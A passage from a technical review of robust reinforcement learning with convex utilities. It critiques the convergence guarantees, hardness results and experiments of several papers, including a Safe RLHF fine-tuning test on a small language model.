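The first phase trains a policy in one environment until it is nearly optimal, then changes the environment slightly in the direction that raises the policy's cost, and repeats. The training step can find a global optimum because, under the paper's assumptions, every stationary point of the policy optimization problem is globally optimal when the environment is fixed and the utility is convex.

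This phase climbs the function $\Phi(\xi)=\min_\pi f(\lambda^{\pi,\xi})$, the lowest cost that any policy can achieve in environment $\xi$. It therefore reverses the order of the robust problem, since the policy now responds to the environment. $\Phi$ can also have corners, so the proof uses a smoothed version,

$$\tilde\Phi(\xi)=\max_{\xi'\in\Xi}\big\{\Phi(\xi')-L\|\xi'-\xi\|^2\big\},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the cost changes with $\xi$. The first phase ends at an environment $\tilde\xi$ that is nearly stationary for $\tilde\Phi$. The policy trained there may still be a bad one.

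For example, suppose action 1 succeeds with probability $\xi$ and action 2 with probability $1-\xi$, and the cost is the probability of failure. If $\xi$ is above 0.5, the best policy always picks action 1, so the adversary lowers $\xi$. Once $\xi$ falls below 0.5, the best policy always picks action 2, so the adversary raises $\xi$. The value of $\xi$ settles near 0.5, but the policy keeps switching between always picking action 1 and always picking action 2, and each of these policies always fails in its worst environment.

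The second phase corrects this by penalising the adversary for moving away from $\tilde\xi$. It solves

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \big\{f(\lambda^{\pi,\xi})-L\|\xi-\tilde\xi\|^2\big\}.$$

The penalty makes the objective strongly concave in $\xi$, so each policy has a unique worst environment that changes gradually with the policy. The algorithm now finds this environment first, then takes one policy step. In the example, with $\tilde\xi=0.5$ and $p$ as the probability of action 1, the penalised worst case is $0.5+(p-0.5)^2/L$. The policy therefore moves to $p=0.5$, which is the robust solution.

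The penalty changes the objective, but the penalty's gradient is zero at $\tilde\xi$. Chen and colleagues prove that the second phase ends close enough to $\tilde\xi$ for this gradient to be negligible, so the final policy and environment are also nearly stationary for the original $f$.

### A stationary pair may not be robust

The guarantee is that no small change to the policy lowers its cost in the paired environment, and no small change to that environment raises the policy's cost. Because the cost is not concave in $\xi$, the policy may perform much worse in a distant environment.

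The road-closure example shows how weak this guarantee can be. With the dispatcher's target fixed at 0.8, the loss is $(p(1-q)-0.8)^2$, where the closure probability $q$ lies between 0 and 0.2. For any fixed $q$, the policy $p=0.8/(1-q)$ makes both the loss and its derivative with respect to $q$ zero, so the first phase never changes its initial environment. The second phase returns the same policy because the penalty for changing $q$ exceeds any increase in loss the adversary could achieve by doing so.

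| Closure probability at the start | Policy returned | Cost in that environment | Worst cost for q from 0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.8 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | p ≈ 0.889 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | p = 1 | 0 | 0.040 |

All three results are exactly stationary, so they meet the guarantee at any precision. Starting at the nominal environment, $q=0$, returns the nominal policy, whose worst-case cost is more than three times the best possible. A stationary point of the worst-case objective $\Gamma$ would be more informative. The nominal policy is not a stationary point of $\Gamma$, because a small increase in $p$ lowers its worst-case cost.

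The sample bound is also far too large to help designers plan a training run. To make both gradients at most $\varepsilon$ in length, the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to $\varepsilon^{-10}(1-\gamma)^{-25}$, ignoring logarithms. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, this factor is $10^{10}\times20^{25}\approx3\times10^{42}$, before any constants. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 1,024, compared with 8 for the best methods with known dynamics. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies it by about 34 million. Typical problems may need far fewer samples than this upper bound.

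### The experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the two-phase algorithm on one simulated problem with 10 states, five actions and $\gamma=0.95$. The utility was the entropy of the state shares. At each state, the adversary could move the transition probabilities by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.01. They tuned the batch sizes and step counts by hand instead of taking them from the theorem, and the resulting total was about $3.1\times10^7$ samples.

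The paper reports that the gradient decays to a small value, but its norm was small from the start and stayed between roughly 0.0046 and 0.0054 during training. This is because transition probabilities in the nominal environment depend only on the next state, not on the current state or the action. Every policy therefore spends the same share of time in each state, so the agent has nothing to learn there.

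The uncertainty set adds very little to this. No policy or permitted environment can move the vector of state shares by more than $0.95\times0.01=0.0095$ from its nominal value. For a typical draw of the nominal probabilities, that changes the entropy by at most about 0.003, out of a maximum of $\log10\approx2.30$. The printed objective also has the wrong sign, which may only be a misprint. As printed, it minimises entropy, which is concave in $\lambda$, so the convergence theorem would not cover it.

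The experiment therefore shows that the code runs and that the gradient stays small. It does not compare the policy with one trained on the nominal dynamics, measure worst-case entropy, or test an environment where actions matter.

### Checking the corners of the uncertainty set

Chen and colleagues' second algorithm is designed to find a global optimum. It requires an uncertainty set that is rectangular across states and polyhedral at each state, so the permitted transition probabilities at each state are the weighted averages of finitely many corners. Under these conditions, any fixed policy has a worst-case environment that uses a corner at every state.

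The proof relies on averaging environments. If a policy has occupancy measure $\lambda_0$ in one environment and $\lambda_1$ in another, any weighted average of $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ is the policy's occupancy measure in a third environment. At each state, the third environment's transition probabilities are a weighted average of those in the first two, where each environment's original weight is multiplied by the time the policy spends in that state there. These weights differ from state to state, so the uncertainty set must be rectangular across states.

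If a worst environment does not use a corner at some state, its transition probabilities there lie on a line between a corner and another permitted point. Its occupancy measure therefore lies between the occupancy measures for these two points. Because $f$ is convex, its value at this measure is at most a weighted average of its values at the other two. Neither of those values can exceed the worst case, so the corner must be equally bad. The proof then replaces the transition probabilities at this state with the corner and repeats the argument for the next state.

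At each step, the algorithm computes the cost and gradient at every combination of corners. It keeps the combinations whose cost is within a tolerance $\sigma_k$ of the worst and looks for one direction that lowers all of their costs:

$$\min_{\|d\|\le1}\ \max_{\xi\in\Xi_k}\ \nabla_\theta f(\lambda^{\theta,\xi})^\top d .$$

Here $\Xi_k$ is the set of combinations kept and $\theta$ the policy's parameters. Following only the worst combination's gradient could raise the cost of another that is almost as bad. Combinations further from the worst don't matter, because the step is too short to make any of them the worst. The step length and the tolerance both shrink in proportion to $1/k$.

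The paper's theorem bounds the gap between the worst-case cost after $K$ steps and the optimum by a constant times $1/K$, plus the error from finding the directions. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ smaller updates to find each direction.

Enumerating combinations of corners makes the method impractical for all but tiny problems. Suppose each of 10 states has one action with uncertain transitions to five possible next states, and the absolute errors in each state may sum to at most a fixed amount. Each corner of this uncertainty set moves as much probability as possible from one next state to another, so there are $5\times4=20$ corners per state, as long as no probability reaches zero. A single policy step would then require $20^{10}\approx10^{13}$ evaluations, which would take about four months at a million per second. With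 the experiment's five actions and 10 possible next states, the same kind of set has 450 corners per state and about $3\times10^{26}$ combinations.

### A gap in the global guarantee

The theorem has a more basic problem than the amount of computation enumeration requires. Its proof requires a single direction that lowers the cost in every environment where the current policy does worse than the robust optimum. But the proof shows only that each of these environments has its own such direction, and these directions can conflict.

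No common direction exists in the following example. An agent enters a building through door 1 with probability $q$ and through door 2 otherwise, where $q$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. It then goes to room A or room B and picks action 1 or action 2, without remembering which door it used. The agent should pick action 1 as often as it enters through door 1, so the cost is the squared difference between the two frequencies. This cost is smooth and convex in $\lambda$, and the uncertainty set has only two corners.

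One policy has zero cost for every $q$. It goes from door 1 to room A and picks action 1 there, and it goes from door 2 to room B and picks action 2 there. A policy that picks each option with probability 0.5 always has a 0.5 share of action 1, so its cost is $0.4^2=0.16$ at both $q=0.1$ and $q=0.9$.

Changing the choice of room has no first-order effect on this policy's cost, because the policy behaves the same way in both rooms. Picking action 1 more often in either room lowers the cost at $q=0.9$ and raises it by the same amount at $q=0.1$. No small step lowers both costs to first order, so the policy is a stationary point of $\Gamma$, although its worst-case cost is far from optimal. Training commonly starts from a uniform policy like this one.

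In the proof, the path toward the optimal policy at $q=0.9$ raises the probability of action 1 in room A nine times as fast as it lowers that probability in room B. At $q=0.1$, the rates are reversed, so each path works only in its own environment.

In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard when the utility is a maximum of linear costs, even if the transitions vary independently at each state-action pair. They prove this by encoding 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem, as a choice of policy.

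In their construction, only the starting state has uncertain transitions, so the number of corners stays manageable as the problem grows, and the difficulty doesn't come from enumerating them. Chen and colleagues assume a smooth utility. The utility in this construction is not smooth, but a close smooth approximation would be just as hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time.

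The result about corners is unaffected and still useful for finding the exact worst case of a fixed policy in a small problem. But the $1/K$ rate has no valid proof for general convex utilities. Chen and colleagues verify all their assumptions for only one family of utilities, a linear cost plus an entropy bonus for varied actions within each state. The new method is unnecessary for that family, because the cost still adds up step by step and a robust Bellman equation applies.

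### When gradient methods still find the optimum

Coupled dynamics can create bad local optima even with an ordinary linear cost. Kitamura and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and two possible environments. Always choosing action 2 has a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for always choosing action 1. However, a small move from action 2 to action 1 at either state helps in one environment but does more harm in the other, so gradient descent stays near the worse policy.

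*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also constructs a problem with a suboptimal strict local minimum. It proves that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with only two possible environments, by encoding the task of dividing a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

Kitamura and colleagues identify two conditions, either of which rules out bad stationary points if every state has some chance of being the starting state. The first is that each policy has a unique worst environment. The second is that, for each policy, one of the worst environments is at least as bad as the others for every state-action pair. The next table applies their results to the problems discussed so far.

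| Uncertain part | Utility | Is every stationary point optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | Linear | Yes |
| Nothing | Convex in λ | Yes |
| Dynamics, rectangular across state-action pairs | Linear | Yes |
| Dynamics, rectangular across states | Linear | Unknown, but dynamic programming finds the optimum |
| Dynamics, a finite coupled list | Linear | No, and NP-hard |
| Dynamics, rectangular across state-action pairs | Convex in λ | No, and NP-hard |

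Chen and colleagues want to solve the problem in the last row. A convex utility acts like a coupled set of linear costs, so rectangular dynamics no longer make the whole problem rectangular.

Designers can ensure the first condition holds by penalising the adversary for departing from the nominal dynamics, as the second phase does around $\tilde\xi$. With a large enough penalty, each policy has a unique worst environment and every stationary policy is optimal for the penalised problem. But a large penalty also weakens the adversary, and in the road-closure example it makes the nominal policy optimal.

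### Robust constrained reinforcement learning

The best-developed special case has several ordinary costs instead of one nonlinear utility. A self-driving car, for instance, should keep its travel time low and its collision risk below a limit, whatever the road conditions. Let $J_0(\pi)$ be the worst-case main cost of policy $\pi$, and let $J_n(\pi)$ be its worst-case $n$th safety cost, with limit $b_n$. The problem is to minimise $J_0(\pi)$ subject to $J_n(\pi)\le b_n$ for every $n$.

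Chen and colleagues include this problem in their framework by making the utility infinite whenever the policy breaks a limit. The resulting utility is convex, but it jumps at the limit. Both of their theorems require bounded gradients, so their algorithms have no guarantee in this case.

If the transitions vary independently at each state-action pair, as in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024), dynamic programming can compute the worst-case value of each cost separately. The usual Lagrangian method combines these costs by minimising the main cost plus a weighted sum of the safety costs, but each cost may have a different worst-case environment. For example, the worst environment for travel time may not be the worst for collisions. The method then adds gradients from different environments, and these can cancel at a bad policy.

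In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) construct, for every discount factor $\gamma$, a problem with only two environments where the Lagrangian objective has a strict local minimum at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$ above its optimum. At $\gamma=0.9$ this bound is about 1.7, compared with a discounted total of 10 for a cost of 1 at every step.

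Their alternative sets a budget $b_0$ for the main cost and treats it as another limit. For a given budget, the algorithm minimises the largest violation,

$$\max\{J_0(\pi)-b_0,\ J_1(\pi)-b_1,\ \dots,\ J_N(\pi)-b_N\}.$$

Each policy step follows only the gradient of the most violated limit. If the main cost is 12 with a budget of 10, and a safety cost is 6 with a limit of 5, the next step lowers the main cost, because its violation is 2 and the safety cost's is 1. An outer search raises the budget if the algorithm can't bring the largest violation to zero, and lowers the budget otherwise. Each round halves the range of possible budgets, so 11 rounds narrow a range of 20 to about 0.01.

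The 2024 paper presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for robust constrained problems. An erratum now states that the guarantee is incorrect. The proof assumed that no average of nonzero gradients can be zero, but $-1$ and $1$ average to zero. Following one gradient at a time avoids adding them, but successive steps can still undo each other when the policy violates two constraints about equally.

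The 2026 hardness result also applies here. Deciding whether any policy satisfies all the limits is NP-hard even with rectangular dynamics, so neither a better proof nor a different efficient algorithm can restore the missing guarantee in general unless P = NP.

The method may still be a good heuristic. The 2024 experiments compared it with Lagrangian methods on randomly generated problems with five safety limits, using 10 random seeds. The dynamics were either fully known or uncertain, with the possibilities given by a list of five environments or a rectangular set. In all three settings, the method quickly found policies that met the limits and kept the main cost function low. The standard Lagrangian method failed to find a policy that met the limits with the rectangular set, and a version that averaged past policies failed with the list of environments.

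With known dynamics, linear programming gives the true optimum, and the method came close to it. The two robust settings had no such reference, so those results show that the method did better than the Lagrangian baselines but not how close it came to the best possible policy.

Ziyi Chen and Heng Huang, who helped develop the general-utility framework, also focused on constraints in a later paper with Shaocong Ma and Yi Zhou, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025). Strong duality would let a Lagrangian method recover the constrained optimum, but it may not hold when the dynamics are uncertain. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) cite both this work and the original framework as examples of the rectangular constrained setting that they prove NP-hard.

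## Training against an uncertain utility with a single worst case

If the dynamics are fixed and only the utility is uncertain, the adversary can change only how the designers score the agent's behaviour, so a policy has the same occupancy measure for every $\xi$. This removes the difficulty behind the hardness results for uncertain dynamics. Liu and colleagues study this case, with $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\lambda_\theta$ for its occupancy measure. They assume that the designers know the formula for $f_\xi$ and can differentiate it, and that the permitted values of $\theta$ and $\xi$ each form a compact convex set. Their first algorithm also requires the cost to be convex in $\lambda$ and $\mu$-strongly concave in $\xi$.

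The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Hold the policy fixed and take $T$ steps uphill in $\xi$, each of the form $\xi\leftarrow\mathrm{proj}_\Xi(\xi+\beta g_\xi)$. Here $g_\xi$ is the estimated gradient in $\xi$, and the projection returns the nearest point in the uncertainty set. The first of these steps starts from the previous round's $\xi$.
2. Hold the new $\xi$ fixed and take one step downhill in the policy, $\theta\leftarrow\mathrm{proj}_\Theta(\theta-\eta g_\theta)$.

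The printed version collects new runs for every uphill step, although one batch could serve all $T$ steps.

### Why a unique worst case makes Γ smooth

The policy step is meant to lower the worst-case objective $\Gamma$, but it uses the gradient of the cost at only one value of $\xi$. Danskin's theorem gives the conditions under which this is also the gradient of $\Gamma$. *A Primal-Dual Smoothing Framework for Max-Structured Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) gives a version that doesn't require convexity in the policy. When the policy moves in a given direction, the rate of change of $\Gamma$ is the largest rate of change of the cost among the current worst-case values of $\xi$. In the target-share example, $\Gamma$ therefore has a corner at $p=0.7$, where the targets 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad.

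If there is only one worst case, $\xi^*(\theta)$, the corner disappears and

$$\nabla\Gamma(\theta)=\nabla_\theta f_{\xi^*(\theta)}(\lambda_\theta).$$

Strong concavity guarantees a single worst case. If two parameters tied for the worst cost, their midpoint would be worse than both by at least $\mu/8$ times the squared distance between them.

Strong concavity also limits how quickly the worst case moves. A small change in the policy changes the gradient in $\xi$ by at most $L_{\xi\theta}$ times the size of the change. Since the cost curves downwards by at least $\mu$, the worst $\xi$ moves at most $L_{\xi\theta}/\mu$ times as far as the policy. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the gradient of $\Gamma$ changes no faster than

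$$L_\Gamma=L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta\xi}L_{\xi\theta}}{\mu},$$

where $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta\xi}$ limit how fast the policy gradient changes with $\theta$ and $\xi$. The second term is the effect of the moving worst case, and it grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches zero.

The target-share cost is convex in $\xi$, so it doesn't qualify. Subtracting a penalty of $3(\xi-0.8)^2$ changes its second derivative in $\xi$ to $2-6=-4$, so $\mu=4$. For $p\ge0.6$, the worst target is now $\xi^*=1.2-p/2$, which moves smoothly with $p$. Substituting it into the penalised cost gives a worst case of $1.5(p-0.8)^2$. Its second derivative is 3, which matches the formula's value of $2+2\times2/4$.

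### A penalty can change the question

The penalised objective is smooth, but its minimum is at the nominal policy, $p=0.8$. That policy has a true worst-case cost of 0.09, compared with 0.04 for the robust policy. The penalty makes the problem easier by removing the protection the designers wanted.

A smaller penalty doesn't help. With a penalty of $c(\xi-0.8)^2$ and $c$ below 1, the penalised cost is still convex in $\xi$, so the worst target is 0.5 or 0.9. Setting the penalised costs at these two targets equal gives $p=0.7+0.1c$. For $c$ above 1, the penalised worst case near $p=0.8$ is $\frac{c}{c-1}(p-0.8)^2$, which is always lowest at $p=0.8$.

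| Penalty weight c | Second derivative in ξ | Policy selected | True worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | p = 0.70 | 0.0400 |
| 0.5 | 1 | p = 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0 | p = 0.80 | 0.0900 |
| 3 | −4 | p = 0.80 | 0.0900 |

A penalty large enough to remove the convexity also removes all the protection. The nominal policy hits the nominal target exactly, so a small change in the target doesn't raise its loss to first order. Any penalty that outweighs the convexity then makes the nominal target the worst case for the nominal policy. The same applies to other squared distances from an uncertain target that the policy can reach.

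Liu and colleagues assume strong concavity and don't suggest creating it with a penalty, but designers whose cost function lacks it may be tempted to. A penalty is reasonable if they regard distant targets as less of a concern, though they should then accept that the nominal policy may be the answer. The penalised problem is unsuitable if they want equal protection against every target in the range.

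The strong concavity assumption also excludes most of the problems that Liu and colleagues use to introduce the framework. One example has a single fixed utility, so there is no worst case to find. The other two, reward-robust and constrained reinforcement learning, have costs that are linear in $\xi$, so $\mu=0$. Strong concavity is sufficient for a smooth $\Gamma$ but not necessary, because the shape of the uncertainty set can also make $\Gamma$ smooth. For example, the return is linear in the reward, but a policy has only one worst reward in Gadot and colleagues' ball-shaped set.

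### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The main theorem bounds the average squared length of $G_\Gamma$, the projected gradient of $\Gamma$. This is the ordinary gradient unless a step would leave the permitted set. If the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/L_\Gamma$, then after $K$ policy steps

$$\overline{\|G_\Gamma\|^2}\ \le\ \frac{8\Delta}{\eta K}+20E_\theta+20\Big(\frac{L_{\theta\xi}}{\mu}\Big)^2\,\overline{\delta^2}.$$

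A bar marks an expected value averaged over the $K$ steps, and $\Delta$ is the initial gap between $\Gamma$ and its lowest possible value.

The proof shows that each step lowers $\Gamma$ by at least $\frac{\eta}{8}\|G_\Gamma\|^2$ minus $\frac{5\eta}{4}$ times the squared error in the gradient. Summing this over all steps gives the bound, since the total decrease can't exceed $\Delta$.

The first term is the optimisation error, which falls as training continues. The second is the sampling error, where $E_\theta$ bounds the expected squared error of the estimated policy gradient. The third comes from stopping the uphill steps before they reach the worst case. The residual $\delta$ is the slope that remains in $\xi$, ignoring any part that points out of the uncertainty set. (The printed theorem takes this residual one round too early; it should be taken at the $\xi$ used in the policy step.)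 A residual of $\delta$ puts $\xi$ within $\delta/\mu$ of the true worst case, so the policy gradient is wrong by at most $L_{\theta\xi}\delta/\mu$.

This comparison of the three terms uses $\gamma=0.95$, ten states, five actions, an initial gap of 1, and a value of 1 for $\mu$ and all the basic constants. Once the factor of $1-\gamma$ missing from the printed gradient is restored, $L_\Gamma$ is about 2,600 and the squared gradient is at most 400. The next table shows what is needed to reduce each term to 1% of that maximum.

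| Error | Requirement for 1% |
|---|---|
| Optimisation | About 5,200 policy steps |
| Sampling | More than 300,000 runs for each policy step |
| Unfinished search for ξ | Residual below about 0.022 |

Sampling contributes the most to these error bounds, although the real errors are usually far smaller. The third requirement also depends on sampling. Liu and colleagues write that the residual vanishes after enough uphill steps, but this is true only with exact gradients. With a finite batch, the steps lead to the worst case for the estimated occupancy measure. The bound for 256 runs of 50 steps allows a typical gradient error of about 0.1, and getting that below 0.022 takes about 2,000 runs, each longer than 50 steps.

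Liu and colleagues choose a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ and report that the squared gradient falls at the rate $1/\sqrt K$. With a constant step size of $1/L_\Gamma$, the first term of their bound falls faster, as $1/K$. After 10,000 steps, this term is 100 times smaller than with a step size of $1/(L_\Gamma\sqrt K)$. The other two terms don't contain $\eta$, so shrinking the step doesn't improve the bound. With either step size, the bound goes to zero only if the sampling error and the residual do too.

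This guarantee is more useful than Chen and colleagues' guarantee for a policy paired with one environment, because it concerns $\Gamma$ itself. For tabular policies, it can also imply a global optimum. The worst-case cost is convex and smooth in $\lambda$ under these assumptions, so Zhang and colleagues' result applies, and every stationary point is a robust optimum if any state can be the starting state. The theorem also requires bounded gradients of the log-probabilities, so a tabular policy must give every action at least a small minimum probability. The optimum is then the best policy that meets this minimum. For neural networks, the guarantee is only a stationary point.

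Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, prove that one uphill step per policy step is enough if the policy moves much more slowly than $\xi$. They make the step size for $\xi$ larger than the policy's by a factor of $16(\kappa+1)^2$, where the condition number $\kappa$ is the largest rate at which the gradients change, divided by $\mu$. With $\kappa=10$, this factor is 1,936. With exact gradients, the number of gradient evaluations grows as $\kappa^2$, about the same as for a nested loop. In reinforcement learning the nested loop has an advantage, because its extra uphill steps can reuse the same runs while every policy step needs new ones.

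### A shortcut for norm balls

If the uncertainty set is a ball of radius $d_0$ around the nominal parameter $\hat\xi$, the tangent shortcut can replace the $T$ uphill steps. For a ball in the $\ell_r$ norm with $r>1$, coordinate $i$ of the tangent's worst point is

$$\hat\xi_i+d_0\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}},\qquad q=\frac{r}{r-1},$$

where $g$ is the gradient in $\xi$ at $\hat\xi$. As $r$ grows, this approaches a move of $d_0$ in every coordinate.

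Liu and colleagues prove that the cost at this point is at most $\frac12L_\xi c^2d_0^2$ below the true worst case, where $L_\xi$ bounds how fast the gradient changes with $\xi$, and $c$ is 1 for a Euclidean ball. A concave function lies on or below its tangent, so the true worst cost is at most the tangent's highest value in the ball. At the chosen point, the actual cost is below the tangent by at most half of $L_\xi$ times the squared distance from $\hat\xi$.

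The shortcut always returns a parameter on the surface of the ball, even when the worst case is inside. Suppose that moving the parameter by $u$ changes a policy's cost by $0.1u-0.5u^2$, and that $u$ may be at most 0.5 in either direction. The worst case is $u=0.1$, which raises the cost by 0.005. The shortcut returns $u=0.5$, which lowers it by 0.075. The gap of 0.08 is within the bound of 0.125, but training would use a parameter that gives the policy a lower cost than the nominal one does.

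In the convergence theorem, the shortcut replaces the residual term with an error of $20L_{\theta\xi}^2\,(L_\xi/\mu)\,c^2d_0^2$ that more training doesn't reduce. (The printed version has an additional factor of $L_{\theta\xi}^2/\mu^2$, which the proof doesn't support.) The error comes from a bound that places the chosen point within $d_0\sqrt{L_\xi/\mu}$ of the worst case in a Euclidean ball. No two points in the ball are more than $2d_0$ apart, so the bound adds information only when $L_\xi/\mu$ is below 4. The shortcut is exact for costs that are linear in $\xi$. For other costs, designers can use it as the starting point for a few ordinary uphill steps.

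### A global guarantee with known dynamics

If the designers know the dynamics and can store $\lambda$ in a table, they can optimise over $\lambda$ directly and recover the policy afterwards. The problem is then convex in $\lambda$ and concave in $\xi$. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for this case alternates one projected step in each variable and returns the averages, $\bar\lambda$ and $\bar\xi$. The theorem bounds the saddle gap:

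$$\max_{\xi\in\Xi} f_\xi(\bar\lambda)-\min_{\lambda} f_{\bar\xi}(\lambda)\ \le\ \frac{D_\Lambda\ell_\lambda+D_\Xi\ell_\xi}{\sqrt K},$$

where $D_\Lambda$ and $D_\Xi$ are the diameters of the two sets, and $\ell_\lambda$ and $\ell_\xi$ bound the gradients.

The gap is the worst-case cost of $\bar\lambda$ minus the lowest cost that any policy can achieve against the single parameter $\bar\xi$. That lowest cost is never higher than the robust optimum, so the worst-case cost of $\bar\lambda$ exceeds the robust optimum by at most the gap. Occupancy measures are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, so if the other three constants equal 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 58,000 steps.

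The theorem assumes strong concavity, but its proof needs only concavity, so it also covers costs that are linear in $\xi$, including the reward-robust problem with a coupled set. The proof analyses an algorithm that updates both variables simultaneously, while the printed algorithm uses the new $\xi$ to update $\lambda$. This difference changes the constant but not the rate, because $\xi$ moves only a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ in each step.

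The method is limited to fairly small problems because each step projects onto the achievable occupancy measures, which requires solving a quadratic program with one variable for every state-action pair. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives a global guarantee for much larger problems with unknown dynamics, but only for a fixed utility.

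### Constraints as an uncertain penalty weight

Liu and colleagues also treat constrained reinforcement learning as a robust problem. Let $V_0$ be the main cost and $V_1$ a safety cost with limit $\tau$, both linear in $\lambda$. The uncertain parameter is the multiplier $\xi\ge0$, the price of each unit by which the safety cost exceeds its limit:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\xi\ge0}\ \big\{V_0+\xi\,(V_1-\tau)\big\}.$$

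If a policy meets the limit, the total under the worst multiplier is $V_0$. If it breaks the limit, the adversary can make the total arbitrarily large, so the policy cannot be optimal.

An algorithm needs a bounded set of multipliers. Liu and colleagues state that if some policy stays strictly within the limit, any compact convex set that contains an optimal multiplier is enough. Their proof shows that such a set gives the correct optimal value, but not that it gives the correct policies.

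A problem with one state and two actions shows the difference. The objective is to minimise $1-p$ subject to $p\le0.4$, where $p$ is the probability of action 1. The solution is $p=0.4$, with an objective value of 0.6. The Lagrangian is $1-p+\xi(p-0.4)$, and the optimal multiplier is $\xi=1$, at which the terms in $p$ cancel.

| Multipliers allowed | Worst case for p above 0.4 | Optimal policies |
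|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 0.64 − 0.1p | p = 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 | every p from 0.4 to 1 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.2 + p | p = 0.4 |

The second row meets the stated condition, but a policy that always picks action 1 has the same objective value as the correct one. The objective is flat at that policy, so gradient descent gets no signal to move away. If the set contains only the multiplier 1, which the condition also permits, every policy has the same objective value.

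If the set is $[0,C]$, the worst case is $V_0$ plus $C$ times the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. This is an exact penalty, meaning that it can give the constrained solution at a finite weight. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) calls the smallest weight that keeps the solution optimal the least exact penalty parameter. This weight is 1 in the example. Ties can occur at exactly this weight, so $C$ must be strictly larger than the optimal multiplier $\xi^*$.

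The amount by which $C$ exceeds $\xi^*$ matters when the solution is only approximate. A policy that exceeds the limit by $v$ has a main cost of at least $V_0^*-\xi^*v$, where $V_0^*$ is the constrained optimum. If its penalised cost is within $\varepsilon$ of $V_0^*$, then $(C-\xi^*)\,v\le\varepsilon$. In the example, an error of 0.01 allows a violation of up to 0.1 when $C=1.1$, but only 0.01 when $C=2$. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a bound of this kind for $C\ge2\xi^*$ in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*.

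They also give a way to choose $C$ without knowing $\xi^*$. For any policy that meets the limit with some slack, the optimal multiplier $\xi^*$ is at most the gap between that policy's main cost and the optimal cost, divided by the slack. The policy that never picks action 1 has a main cost of 1 and a slack of 0.4. Since the optimal cost can't be negative, $\xi^*$ is at most $1/0.4=2.5$, so $C=5$ is safe.

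The Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier, so Liu and colleagues' main theorem doesn't apply to it. Lin and colleagues cover this case, but with much weaker bounds. With sampled gradients, halving the error takes up to 256 times as many evaluations, compared with 16 times under strong concavity. Because $\Gamma$ can have corners, they guarantee only that the policy is close to a point with a small slope. Ding and colleagues prove a stronger result for ordinary constrained problems. With exact gradients and a table-based policy, both the cost gap and the violation fall as $1/\sqrt K$, regardless of the number of states. But these are averages over training, so policies that more than meet the limit can offset ones that break it, and the final policy may be either kind.

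Subtracting a small quadratic penalty in the multiplier can give a guarantee for the final policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) and *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) both regularise the Lagrangian for this purpose. With a penalty of $\frac\mu2\xi^2$, the worst multiplier in the example is $(p-0.4)/\mu$, and the best policy is $p=0.4+\mu$. Setting $\mu=0.05$ gives $p=0.45$, which exceeds the limit of 0.4, but lowering the limit to 0.35 brings $p$ back to 0.4. The multipliers no longer need an upper bound, because strong concavity gives a single worst case even in an unbounded set, as *Tight Stochastic Condition-Number Dependence in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) notes.

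This penalty is much less harmful than the one in the target-share example. A linear cost has no convexity for the penalty to offset, so any positive $\mu$ is enough, and designers can make the distortion as small as they like. Training is slower, though, because $L_\Gamma$ is $1/\mu=20$ here and grows as $\mu$ shrinks.

### The language-model experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the first algorithm on a constrained problem from *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training language models to be helpful while limiting harm. A reward model scores the helpfulness of each response, and a separate cost model scores its harmfulness. The policy should maximise the average reward $R$ while keeping the average cost $C$ at or below a limit $d$, so the objective is

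$$f_\xi(\lambda)=-R(\lambda)+\xi\,(C(\lambda)-d),\qquad \xi\in[0,\xi_{\max}].$$

The experiment fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, on PKU-SafeRLHF-10k, a dataset of human preferences about safety. The reward and cost models had 7 billion parameters each. In each round, the language model wrote eight responses to every prompt in a batch, the algorithm took ten steps in $\xi$ with a step size of 0.5, and PPO updated the policy. The limit $d$ was 0. Over five random seeds, the combined objective fell steadily and then levelled off.

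This shows that the procedure can run stably on a small language model, but it does little to test the theory. The objective is linear in $\xi$, so the strong-concavity theorem doesn't apply. It is also linear in $\lambda$, so the algorithm never has to estimate an occupancy measure or differentiate a nonlinear utility. The ten steps in $\xi$ are equivalent to a single step of size 5, because they all use the same batch and the gradient, $\hat C-d$, doesn't depend on $\xi$. Apart from the size of that step, the procedure is close to Safe RLHF, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes as PPO with a multiplier that changes during training.

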